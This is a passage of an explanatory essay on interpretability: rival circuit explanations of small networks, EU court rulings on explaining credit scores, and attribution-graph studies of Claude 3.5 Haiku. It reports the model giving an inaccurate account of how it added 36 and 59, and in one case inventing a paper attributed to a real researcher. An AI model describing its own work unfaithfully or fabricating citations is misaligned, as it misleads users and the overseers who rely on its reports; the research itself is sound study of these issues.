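These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement, because a network can contain two circuits that each compute the function. Showing that a circuit works by itself also doesn't show that the intact network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter standards should require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Exclusive or is also unusually easy to fit, since it has only four possible inputs, apart from a little random noise. When the researchers trained one network to compute several logical functions at once, the number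 of interpretations fell as they added functions, up to four. But it did not fall to one, and choosing the simplest interpretation did not narrow them to one either.

They also ask whether it matters that several explanations fit the same network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that works. That isn't enough for someone who wants to know whether the network answered "true" because it had ruled out the case of both inputs being true, and the standard tests don't show whether it did in this network.

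### Translations that fit any procedure

An explanation of a network always includes a translation, which specifies which activations stand for each variable in the procedure. In the modular addition network, the translation uses sines and cosines. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to act as translations and allowed them to be very complicated.

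One of their tests used sentences like one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The candidate procedure uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. The researchers ran a language model on two sentences and translated the activations from each. They then swapped the part that was supposed to hold the variable, translated the result back into activations and let the model finish. They counted how often the model produced the name the procedure predicted.

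With a flexible enough translation, it did so 100 per cent of the time, even in language models with random parameters. These models had never been trained and could not do the task, so the translation must have supplied the ability. The researchers had trained the translation to produce the right names, and it learned to do so from the information about the sentence that remained in the random activations.

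Sutter and colleagues also proved that if a network does a task correctly, a perfect translation exists for any procedure that does the same task. The proof assumes that the network is large enough for the procedure, that its layers can produce every answer, and that every input produces different activations in every layer. The last assumption helps explain why the theorem holds. If the activations identify the input, a translation can in effect use them to look up the value of any variable in any procedure for that input. The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, which get the task wrong, so the evidence for those comes from the experiments.

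A translation may exist even if nobody can find it. In another task, the researchers tested a procedure that begins by copying its first input, and all their translations stayed at around 50 per cent. They think the translations were too small.

### The wall and the rock

Philosophers had already raised this problem for physical objects in general. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system goes through the states of every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between states by fixed rules. Searle, who proposed the Chinese room argument, argued that any sufficiently complex object is running any given program under some description. His best-known example is a wall that runs a word processor. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes both claims and notes that people paid little attention to what it takes to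 run a program until critics made such arguments.

Suppose a machine goes through the states A, B and A, while a rock warming in the sun goes through three temperatures. If we label the first and third temperatures "A" and the second "B", the rock also goes through A, B and A. With enough distinct states, the same method works for any sequence, including the one a computer goes through when it runs a word processor. If that is all it takes to run a program, then we learn almost nothing about a brain or a language model from being told that it carries out a certain procedure.

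The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1996 that much more is needed. The labelled rock matches only what the machine actually did. To run the program, the rock would also have to match what the machine would have done if it had started in a different state or received a different input. A calculator that shows 7 after someone enters 3 + 4 would have shown 8 if they had entered 3 + 5, which is why people can rely on it. Chalmers also required the system to have separate parts corresponding to the parts of the program's state, with matching causal relations between them.

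As with the rock's history, anyone who can freely label the states in a numerical trace can make it fit any procedure that gives the same answer. With a language model, researchers can at least run experiments to test what would have happened under different conditions.

Counterfactuals don't completely solve the problem. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that anyone allowed to define states arbitrarily, by joining unrelated conditions with "or", can match the counterfactuals too. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) answers that a real implementation must respond to interventions because it is physically organised to update the relevant variables, and that an arbitrary labelling lacks this organisation. This is a good answer to the rock but is less decisive for a neural network, because the translations that Sutter and colleagues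 trained do respond correctly to interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore describe the new theorem as an even stronger argument of Putnam's kind.

### Whether limits on the translation help

The obvious remedy is to forbid complicated translations. Most interpretability researchers allow only linear ones, in which each variable corresponds to certain directions in the space of activations. Some evidence supports this limit. One model in the mango experiment began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The linear translation's success rose roughly along with the model's accuracy, but the most flexible translation was nearly perfect from the start, before the model had learned the task.

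Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a principled argument for linearity. The linear translation sometimes did better than the model itself, so it too may have been learning part of the task. Allowing only linear translations could also miss procedures that a network really uses. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that repeat sequences of symbols and store them in a clearly non-linear way, though they know of no such case in a pretrained large language model. The limit also wouldn't reduce the 45,543 interpretations of the exclusive-or network, which all came from simple translations that divide up the activations of individual neurons.

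In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test only whether two networks share an explanation, so they don't have to choose one. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 once, and built a hundred networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high on their test. Pairs that sorted by different methods averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one sorted and the other counted scored 0.01. The test is useful, but it compares activations linearly and depends on a chosen level of detail. Sun and Toneva concluded that without such a level, the idea of two networks sharing a procedure breaks down.

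Limiting the translation therefore replaces the question of which procedure a network uses with the question of which translations are fair. This is still progress, because researchers can test a translation on cases that weren't used to find it. Sutter and colleagues' flexible translation did badly on sentences with names it had not seen in training. Researchers can also repeat the search for a translation on an untrained network. If the search succeeds there, its success on the trained network is not evidence of what training produced.

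Geiger and colleagues make prediction the main test of an explanation. They are willing to say that a network implements every procedure that some translation fits, but they think only some of these procedures explain its behaviour. For example, if a child compares the pictures within each of two pairs to judge whether the pairs match in the same way, the child should also be able to do this with pairs of arrows. An account that fits only the original pictures doesn't predict this.

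The explanation of the modular addition network holds up well by these standards. Nanda and colleagues used a fixed transform, which could hardly have learned addition itself, and their explanation correctly predicted which parts the network didn't need. But the multiplication network shows that a fixed transform can also be the wrong one, and no single limit seems likely to suit every network. Testing new inputs can't decide between two explanations that agree on every input, as they do for exclusive or. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem.

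A state has content only if it can be wrong, so the choice of translation also affects whether a network has such states. Suppose a network that compares shapes treats one particular circle and oval as the same. Under one translation, it represents whether two shapes are the same, and it made a mistake. Under another, it represents whether they are "the same, or this circle and this oval", and it made no mistake. The second translation fits the activations better. Anyone who says the network was wrong has to prefer the first, perhaps because it is simpler or better predicts what the network will do after more training. If any translation that fits were acceptable, researchers could find states about almost anything in almost any network and describe every error as a correct answer to a more contrived question.

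## The credit score: a court on what counts as an explanation

Researchers explained the addition networks to other researchers. European law requires companies to explain certain automated decisions to the people affected. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what such an explanation must contain. The case was about a credit score and did not depend on a neural network, but the court held that a complete account of a calculation doesn't explain its result.

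### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

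The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, but the score showed very good credit, so it could hardly explain the refusal. An Austrian court held in 2019 that the company had broken the law. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, found that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new. CK challenged this finding in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose.

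The expert wanted the company to give CK the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. She could then have recalculated her score. The expert also wanted the company to disclose other people's results, so that CK could check that it really used this formula. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Richard de la Tour (2024) puts the number at 25 or more comparable cases. As the case's Advocate General, he gave the judges an independent opinion before they decided. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required the company to go this far.

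### What the judges required

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", which the official translations of the GDPR render differently. Some emphasise that the information should be useful or relevant, and others that it should be important. The English and German words can mean both that people can understand the information and that it is worth having. The judges decided that these meanings complement one another. They added that the GDPR elsewhere requires companies to provide such information concisely and in plain language.

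The judges reasoned that the GDPR lets people respond to an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. CK therefore had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she could understand which data it had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

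By this standard, an explanation is for a particular person and has to help that person do something. A formula that explains a score to a statistician may explain nothing to CK. The Alignment Research Center's estimates and Gross and colleagues' proofs, by contrast, need no human reader. Richard de la Tour therefore thought that a company could volunteer technical details if it also gave the customer enough information to understand them. Some evidence suggests that details alone can do harm. The legal blog Data Protection Report cites research by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority on explaining credit decisions, in which people who learned more about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average.

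An explanation also has to match the calculation that produced the decision. Researchers call such an explanation faithful. Anyone can understand "equal weighting", but it doesn't explain the refusal if the company calculated the operator's score in some other way, as it apparently did. The CJEU held that in that case the company would have to explain the procedure behind the score the operator used, including why it differed from the one CK received. The formula would have been faithful, but most customers wouldn't have understood it.

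CK could not easily have discovered this if the two scores had matched. Richard de la Tour wanted customers to be able to check that the stated method and criteria had led to the result. The CJEU did not adopt that test, but it ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

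### An invented score

Suppose a company gives every applicant 620 points. It subtracts 40 for each late payment in the past two years, adds 5 for each year at the current address, and subtracts 20 for each application for credit in the past six months. Applicants need at least 580 points. One applicant has a late payment, has lived at her address for two years and has applied for credit twice.

A full list of the operations would read: multiply 1 by 40, multiply 2 by 5, multiply 2 by 20, subtract the first result from 620, add the second, subtract the third, compare 550 with 580, refuse. The list is correct, and she could check the arithmetic. But she couldn't learn from it what any of the numbers stand for or what she might dispute.

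The company could instead tell her that it would have accepted her without the late payment. If she had in fact paid on time, she would then know what to contest and what evidence to look for.

If the numbers were labelled, she could work this out from the list herself, because the formula is short. Real scores can be much more complicated. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, used more than 250 criteria for its older scores, according to a presentation by Blasek (2025). A small neural network with 250 inputs and one layer of 100 neurons would need 25,100 multiplications per applicant. Labelling all of them would not help her much, but the sentence about the late payment would be just as short.

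### What the short statement leaves out

The late payment is not the only thing that would have made a difference:

| Change to the applicant's data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No late payment | 590 | Accepted |
| No applications for credit | 590 | Accepted |
| One application for credit | 570 | Refused |
| Eight years at the address | 580 | Accepted |

Three of these changes would have led the company to accept her, so it could truthfully mention any one of them. If it mentioned only her address, she wouldn't learn about the mistaken late payment. Here it could list all three. But with 250 criteria, 31,125 pairs might matter in combination, and a list of everything that would have changed the result would no longer be concise. The company then has to choose which changes to mention, and the best choice depends on what the applicant wants to do. She needs to know about data that may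 be wrong or that the company shouldn't have used if she wants to contest the decision, and about what she can change if she wants to get a contract next year.

Such statements also assume that everything else stays the same. Suppose she could have paid on time only by applying for a loan. She would have gained 40 points and lost 20, leaving her with 570, and the company would still have refused her.

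A true statement about a decision can also leave out how it was made. A second company might refuse everyone with a late payment and accept everyone else. Like the first company, it could truthfully tell her that it would have accepted her without the late payment. At the first company, she could also have succeeded by not applying for credit elsewhere, but at the second nothing else would have helped. She might reasonably object to the second company that one late payment shouldn't outweigh everything else in her record. The statement doesn't tell her whether she has grounds to object, because it is true of both companies.

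In Richard de la Tour's view, companies should describe their method, their criteria and how they weight them. That would solve this problem for a points system, but it works less well for a neural network, where the effect of one fact can depend on all the others. A late payment might lower a new borrower's score a lot and barely change the score of someone with a long record, so an average weight would be wrong for both.

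Perhaps no one knows the principles a large network applies. Data Protection Report says it is unclear what a company owes a customer when even the model's developers may not fully understand how it reaches a decision. The company could still change one input, run the model again and tell the customer how different data would have changed the result, but it could not describe the principles the model applied. Researchers can run the same test on the 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest number, although they can't say what most of its neurons do. Since complexity is no excuse, a strict reading of the judgment would stop companies from using such a model for these decisions. The CJEU did not say that, and it left the Vienna court free to accept the simpler statement about different data.

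CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, calls such statements a good method. It cites *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, a 2018 article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. As the title indicates, the method doesn't require anyone to know how the model works. That makes it practical for companies, but it also means a customer can get a satisfactory explanation of a refusal without anyone explaining the model.

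### Rulings since 2025

German courts have generally asked for more than a statement about different data. In April 2025, the regional court in Bayreuth, Bavaria (LG Bayreuth, 2025) held that a credit agency must explain which data affect a score, how they affect it, and with what weight. Later that year, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden considered the case of a woman whose loan application was rejected by a lender after SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96 per cent, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The court required an explanation specific to her score. Abstract or general information was not enough, according to a summary by the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland.

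Regulators have enforced the same duty. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after the company automatically rejected credit card applications and, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, gave boilerplate answers to questions about the rejections.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave the most detailed ruling in October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, by the lawyer Pfitzer (2026), describes the case of a man who received a table of his scores from SCHUFA, with a rating between "++" and "–" for each type of data. For enquiries from the same bank, the probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and SCHUFA did not explain the differences. The judges held that the table would not be enough if the scores had led to a decision against him. SCHUFA would have to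 explain how it arrives at each rating, how it weights the types of data against one another, and why his scores varied so much. Following the CJEU, the judges did not require SCHUFA to disclose a complex formula or every step.

SCHUFA nevertheless won its appeal, and the case went back to a court in Dresden. The man is entitled to this explanation only if another company relied heavily on a score in deciding whether to deal with him, and the Dresden court had not established that. The judges made this easier to prove. If SCHUFA sends a score to a company that makes an unfavourable decision at around the same time, courts will presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on that. Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a June ruling by Austria's highest administrative court, likewise requires an actual decision that affected the person, not just a possible one.

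Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, objects that people can now find out how a score works only after they have been refused a loan or a flat because of it. This is a serious drawback, since someone who saw the weighting earlier might correct a mistake before it did any harm. But this restriction fits the purpose the CJEU gave the explanation, because people have nothing to contest until a decision has gone against them. The German judges also found no right under the GDPR to learn how scientifically sound a score is. A customer can therefore receive everything the law requires without finding out whether the model predicts well.

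None of these rulings settles what a company must explain when it uses a neural network. The German judgments describe SCHUFA's method as a "mathematical-statistical procedure" (translated in Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). The method compares a person with groups of people who had similar data in the past. The EU's AI Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of decisions made with high-risk AI systems, and CDBF expects the CJEU's reasoning could help define that right.

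A company can also make its model easier to explain. In 2026 SCHUFA began replacing its older scores with one based on twelve criteria. Hubrig doubts that the new score is as transparent as SCHUFA claims, but a customer can at least read the twelve criteria and ask about each one.

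## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, and how it says it does

Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given her data equal weight, but she couldn't compare that statement with the calculation. Language models also explain their answers when asked, and researchers who can see a model's activations can check the explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) checked an explanation from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They traced how the model adds 36 and 59, then asked it how it had reached the answer. It described the method children learn at school, which differs from the one they had traced.

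### Building an attribution graph

Many neurons in language models seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which made it hard to understand a model by reading the neurons in its feed-forward steps one by one, as the Alignment Research Center did with its small networks. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons has to spread each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

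To get around this, Lindsey and colleagues studied a more readable substitute for the model. Its units are called features, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained it. Each feature computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream at one layer and stays at zero unless the sum passes a threshold. An active feature adds to the feed-forward outputs of its own layer and later ones. Training adjusts the features to keep these outputs close to the original model's while keeping few features active. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but on average only 235 are active at each token.

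Features come out of training without labels, so researchers label each one by reading passages in which it is active and checking which output tokens it makes more likely. For example, one feature might be active on the word "digital" and another just before the name of a capital city.

For each prompt they study, the researchers then make the substitute match the original exactly. They copy the attention weights from the original model's run, and wherever the substitute's numbers still differ from the original's, they add the difference as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. With the attention weights fixed, the effects of earlier features on a later one add up, and the sum determines whether the later feature is active. Each effect, or link, is the earlier feature's activation times a weight.

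Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature that makes the output "Austin" more likely has a threshold of 1 and three incoming links. The link from a "Texas" feature is its activation of 5 times a weight of 0.6, or 3. The link from a "say a capital" feature is 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the link from an error node is 0.5. The total of 5.5 exceeds the threshold, so the "Austin" feature is active, and more than half of its input comes from "Texas".

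An attribution graph shows all such links, from the tokens of the prompt to the scores for the next token. Even a short prompt can have millions of them, so before pruning the graph is no easier to read than the numerical trace. The researchers calculate how much each node influences the output along all paths, then remove those with little influence. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by only 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group similar ones by hand. For a prompt containing "Digital", they combined three features that respond to the word in different contexts, because only the fact that it starts with a D mattered there.

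The graph describes the substitute, and the original model might work differently, so the last step is to test the original. The researchers suppress a group of features in it, for instance by reversing the sign of the group's activations, and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. In the invented example, reversing "Texas" would change its link from 3 to −3 and the total from 5.5 to −0.5, so the "Austin" feature would switch off. The researchers choose their labels and groups before they see what the interventions do.

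### Two paths to 95

Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the model answers 95. In the attribution graph, one path estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

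The last-digit path depends on a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which Ameisen and colleagues call a lookup-table feature. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have. The researchers established this by running the model on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting when each feature was active.

They also explain why the model needs this intermediate step. A single feature that adds up its inputs and is active when the total passes a threshold can't detect every way of making 5 without also being active for other results. Suppose it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 supply the same four inputs in different pairs, and their combined total is the same. So at least one of them must also pass the threshold, and the feature would be active for 4 or 6 as well. The model avoids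 this by first detecting particular pairs of digits and then combining the pairs that give the same result.

The interventions mostly agreed with the graph:

| Features suppressed | Effect |
|---|---|
| A number ends in 6 | The answer becomes 98 |
| A number ends in 9 | The answer becomes 91 |
| One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | The answer spreads over a range of about 5 |
| The rough size of either number | The rough-size path weakens and the last-digit path doesn't |

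The answer 98 would make sense if the model added 9 to itself in the last-digit path and kept the rough size of the sum. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the exact digits.

The same lookup-table feature is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* where the model has to predict the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model has learned something more general than a list of answers to sums, although it is still unclear how it recognises that a citation calls for addition.

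Nanda and colleagues' small network added by turning numbers into angles, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found similar circular patterns in language models. Ameisen and colleagues regard Haiku's rough and precise features as essentially versions of that method, but some of the features, such as one for sums that start with a 9, don't fit a description in terms of waves. The two descriptions of the same behaviour may both be partly right, as with the clock and the pizza.

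### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They also made an attribution graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before.

In the school method, the tens digit depends on the last digits because of the carried 1. According to the graph, the rough-size path doesn't depend on a carry, and it stayed mostly intact when the researchers suppressed the last-digit features. The change from 95 to 98 alone would not rule out carrying, since 9 + 9 also carries a 1.

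The model's explanation correctly shows why the answer is 95, and the model does use one fact from it, that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. But the explanation doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues think this mismatch arose because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusted its parameters until it got sums right, by whatever procedure worked. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying.

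This example shows that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be fluent and mathematically correct and still be weak evidence about the computation. Without the attribution graph, nobody would have had much reason to doubt Claude's explanation. But a single example doesn't show that everything models write about themselves is false.

### Texas and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The graph contained both a two-step route to this answer and a memorised one. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to favour "Austin". In the memorised route, "Dallas" was linked directly to "Austin".

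To test the two-step path, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the original prompt and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it continued with something that wasn't a capital.

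This experiment closely matches the one on the cabinet prompt that would show whether a model represents the subject's number. Replacing Texas with California in an intermediate step changed the answer to Sacramento, as it would for a person who had confused the two states. The experiment is also less vulnerable to Sutter and colleagues' objection that a flexible translation can do the task itself, because the substitute was trained only to reproduce activations, not to get from California to Sacramento.

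In another experiment, the model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line, so it did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

Suppressing "rabbit" at that point made the model write a different line that ended naturally with "habit". Activating a feature for "green" gave a line ending in "green". In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time. One of the failures ended with "a timid hare", so the inserted feature had affected the line's meaning without producing the exact word. The same change at other tokens in the couplet had no effect on the last word. The planned word also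 influenced the words before it. For example, "rabbit" made the model more likely to write "like", which prepares for a comparison. But the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the substitute may have had no feature for the planned word.

These results make it misleading to say that the model is "only" predicting the next word. At each step it still outputs scores for the next token, but at the line break it also computes something about a word that comes seven words later. Training can produce this because attention lets later positions use what the model computed at earlier ones, so a computation that doesn't help predict the next token may improve a later prediction. With the Dallas prompt, the model represents Texas without writing the word. Given "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", it computes 9, which would be the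 wrong output, and uses it to get 27.

Some features are also more general than words. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found many of the same features active in all three. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. This worked only when they activated the new features at about four times their natural strength, so the result doesn't show that the model would ordinarily get into such a state.

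The "Texas" features carry information about Texas, and the model uses that information. They are a better candidate for content about the world than grammatical number is, although someone could object that training gave them only the function of getting the next token right. Whether the model infers that the capital is Austin depends on what inference requires. The model moves from one internal state to another through a step that also works for California, so the step isn't tied to one stored phrase. But Boghossian's condition requires the model to take the first fact to support the second, and nothing in the graph shows that it does.

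### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even there they explained only a small part of what the model did. The examples therefore show that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme or reasons in two steps, but not how often.

Part of the trouble is that the substitute reproduces the model's feed-forward outputs inexactly, with a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues also tested their largest substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model without correcting its errors. On prompts that the original got right without being very confident, the substitute chose the same next token only about half the time. Error nodes make the numbers match again but explain nothing. In one example, the model refused a request for malware whose letters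 had been scrambled to disguise it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had led to the refusal.

Copying the attention weights also means that the graph can't show why the model attended to one token rather than another. For example, if a text mentions Aunt Sally and "Aunt" then appears again, the model will predict "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but leaves out that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, when the model correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model had identified B as correct.

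The substitute can also produce the right output through different steps from the original's. *Circuit Tracing* describes a case in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark may reinforce each other over several layers in the original, while the substitute does everything in one step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy network whose true procedure the researchers knew. The substitute turned a procedure with several steps into a sum of single steps, and the penalty for active features favored this. This kind of error hides intermediate steps, so it gives little reason to doubt that the "Texas" step exists, though the graph may omit other steps.

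Researchers guard against such errors mainly by intervening on the original model. The graphs predicted fairly well what a change would do one layer later, but much less well after many layers. The tests are also coarse, because researchers usually change a whole group of features and choose the layers where the change has the most effect.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) explains why a plausible explanation isn't enough. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. It had made so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance. Many interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. The Dallas experiment is stronger evidence,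 since a network with random parameters would not have answered "Sacramento", but the labels on individual features are more doubtful.

Those labels take a lot of human work. When the method succeeds, a trained researcher can usually understand a graph in one or two hours, and testing the explanation takes longer. Even with addition, researchers who labelled features from text alone thought the feature for a 6 and a 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They noticed the mistake only because they could test every pair of numbers, which isn't possible for features about, say, refusing a request. Many features are also narrower than their labels suggest. Lindsey, Ameisen and their colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found no feature active for all twelve.

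Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since rebuilt the method for small open models, so other researchers can test it without access to Claude. The method's basic problems with attention and errors remain.

### Neurons or features

If researchers could read single neurons, they could do without the substitute and its errors. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in 2025 and found features much easier to interpret than neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of the field had been wrong about neurons. Cammarata had helped to create the earlier view, and one of its best-known examples was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

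Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 per cent of these have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Better tools and newer models account for much of the change, as does a different idea of what counts as one job. One neuron first learned to detect "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who hadn't watched it develop might say that it had two unrelated jobs rather than one that had grown. Cammarata admits that the 90 per cent depends on what one counts as a single job and on how weak an activation one includes.

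In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make the claim testable. In a related model, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero on each forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. They still found some neurons that combine unrelated things.

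Anthropic published similar findings in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active in seemingly unrelated questions, about the author of the fourth Gospel and about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Many neurons usually contribute to recalling a fact, but most of them represent something related to it. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons can also be used to steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, though they are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained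 on labelled examples.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grow. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has so many more in total.

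Cammarata's case against the older view of neurons seems strong, and describing real parts of a model has a clear advantage over describing a substitute. But this doesn't mean the model as a whole is nearly explained. The Alignment Research Center's researchers knew the exact rule for every neuron in their 432-parameter network and still couldn't explain its accuracy, because they didn't know how the neurons worked together. Readable neurons are a better starting point for an attribution graph, but someone still has to find the links, explain the attention weights and test the result.

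### Whether a model can report its own states

Although Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 was wrong, Lindsey and colleagues found one simple case in which the model's reports about itself do depend on what is happening inside it. The model has features for being unable to answer a question, and these are active by default. Features for a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them, so the model answers. By changing these features, the researchers could make the model respond as if it had information it lacked. So when the model reports that it can't answer, the report depends on an internal state, but that state may only track whether a name is familiar. In one case, the model recognised a researcher's name and invented a paper attributed to that researcher.

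Asking a model about its states in conversation can't settle the matter, because the model may only be imitating its training text. The same problem applied to ChatGPT's answers about Searle's argument. Introspection is hard to study even in people, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that some researchers think it is an elaborate illusion.

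Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested a model's reports against a known fact. The experimenter finds a pattern of activation associated with a concept, such as bread, and adds it to the model's activations while the model reads an unrelated prompt. The experimenter then asks whether the model notices an inserted thought and, if so, what it is about. The text contains no clue, so a model that answers correctly more often than chance must be responding in some way to the inserted pattern.

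Claude Opus detected the insertion about one time in five, according to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026). In a hundred trials with nothing inserted, it never reported an insertion. These trials matter because a model that always reported an insertion would detect every real one. If the true false-alarm rate were above 3 per cent, a hundred trials would produce no false alarms less than 5 per cent of the time, so the detections are very unlikely to be lucky guesses. Lindsey nevertheless called the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

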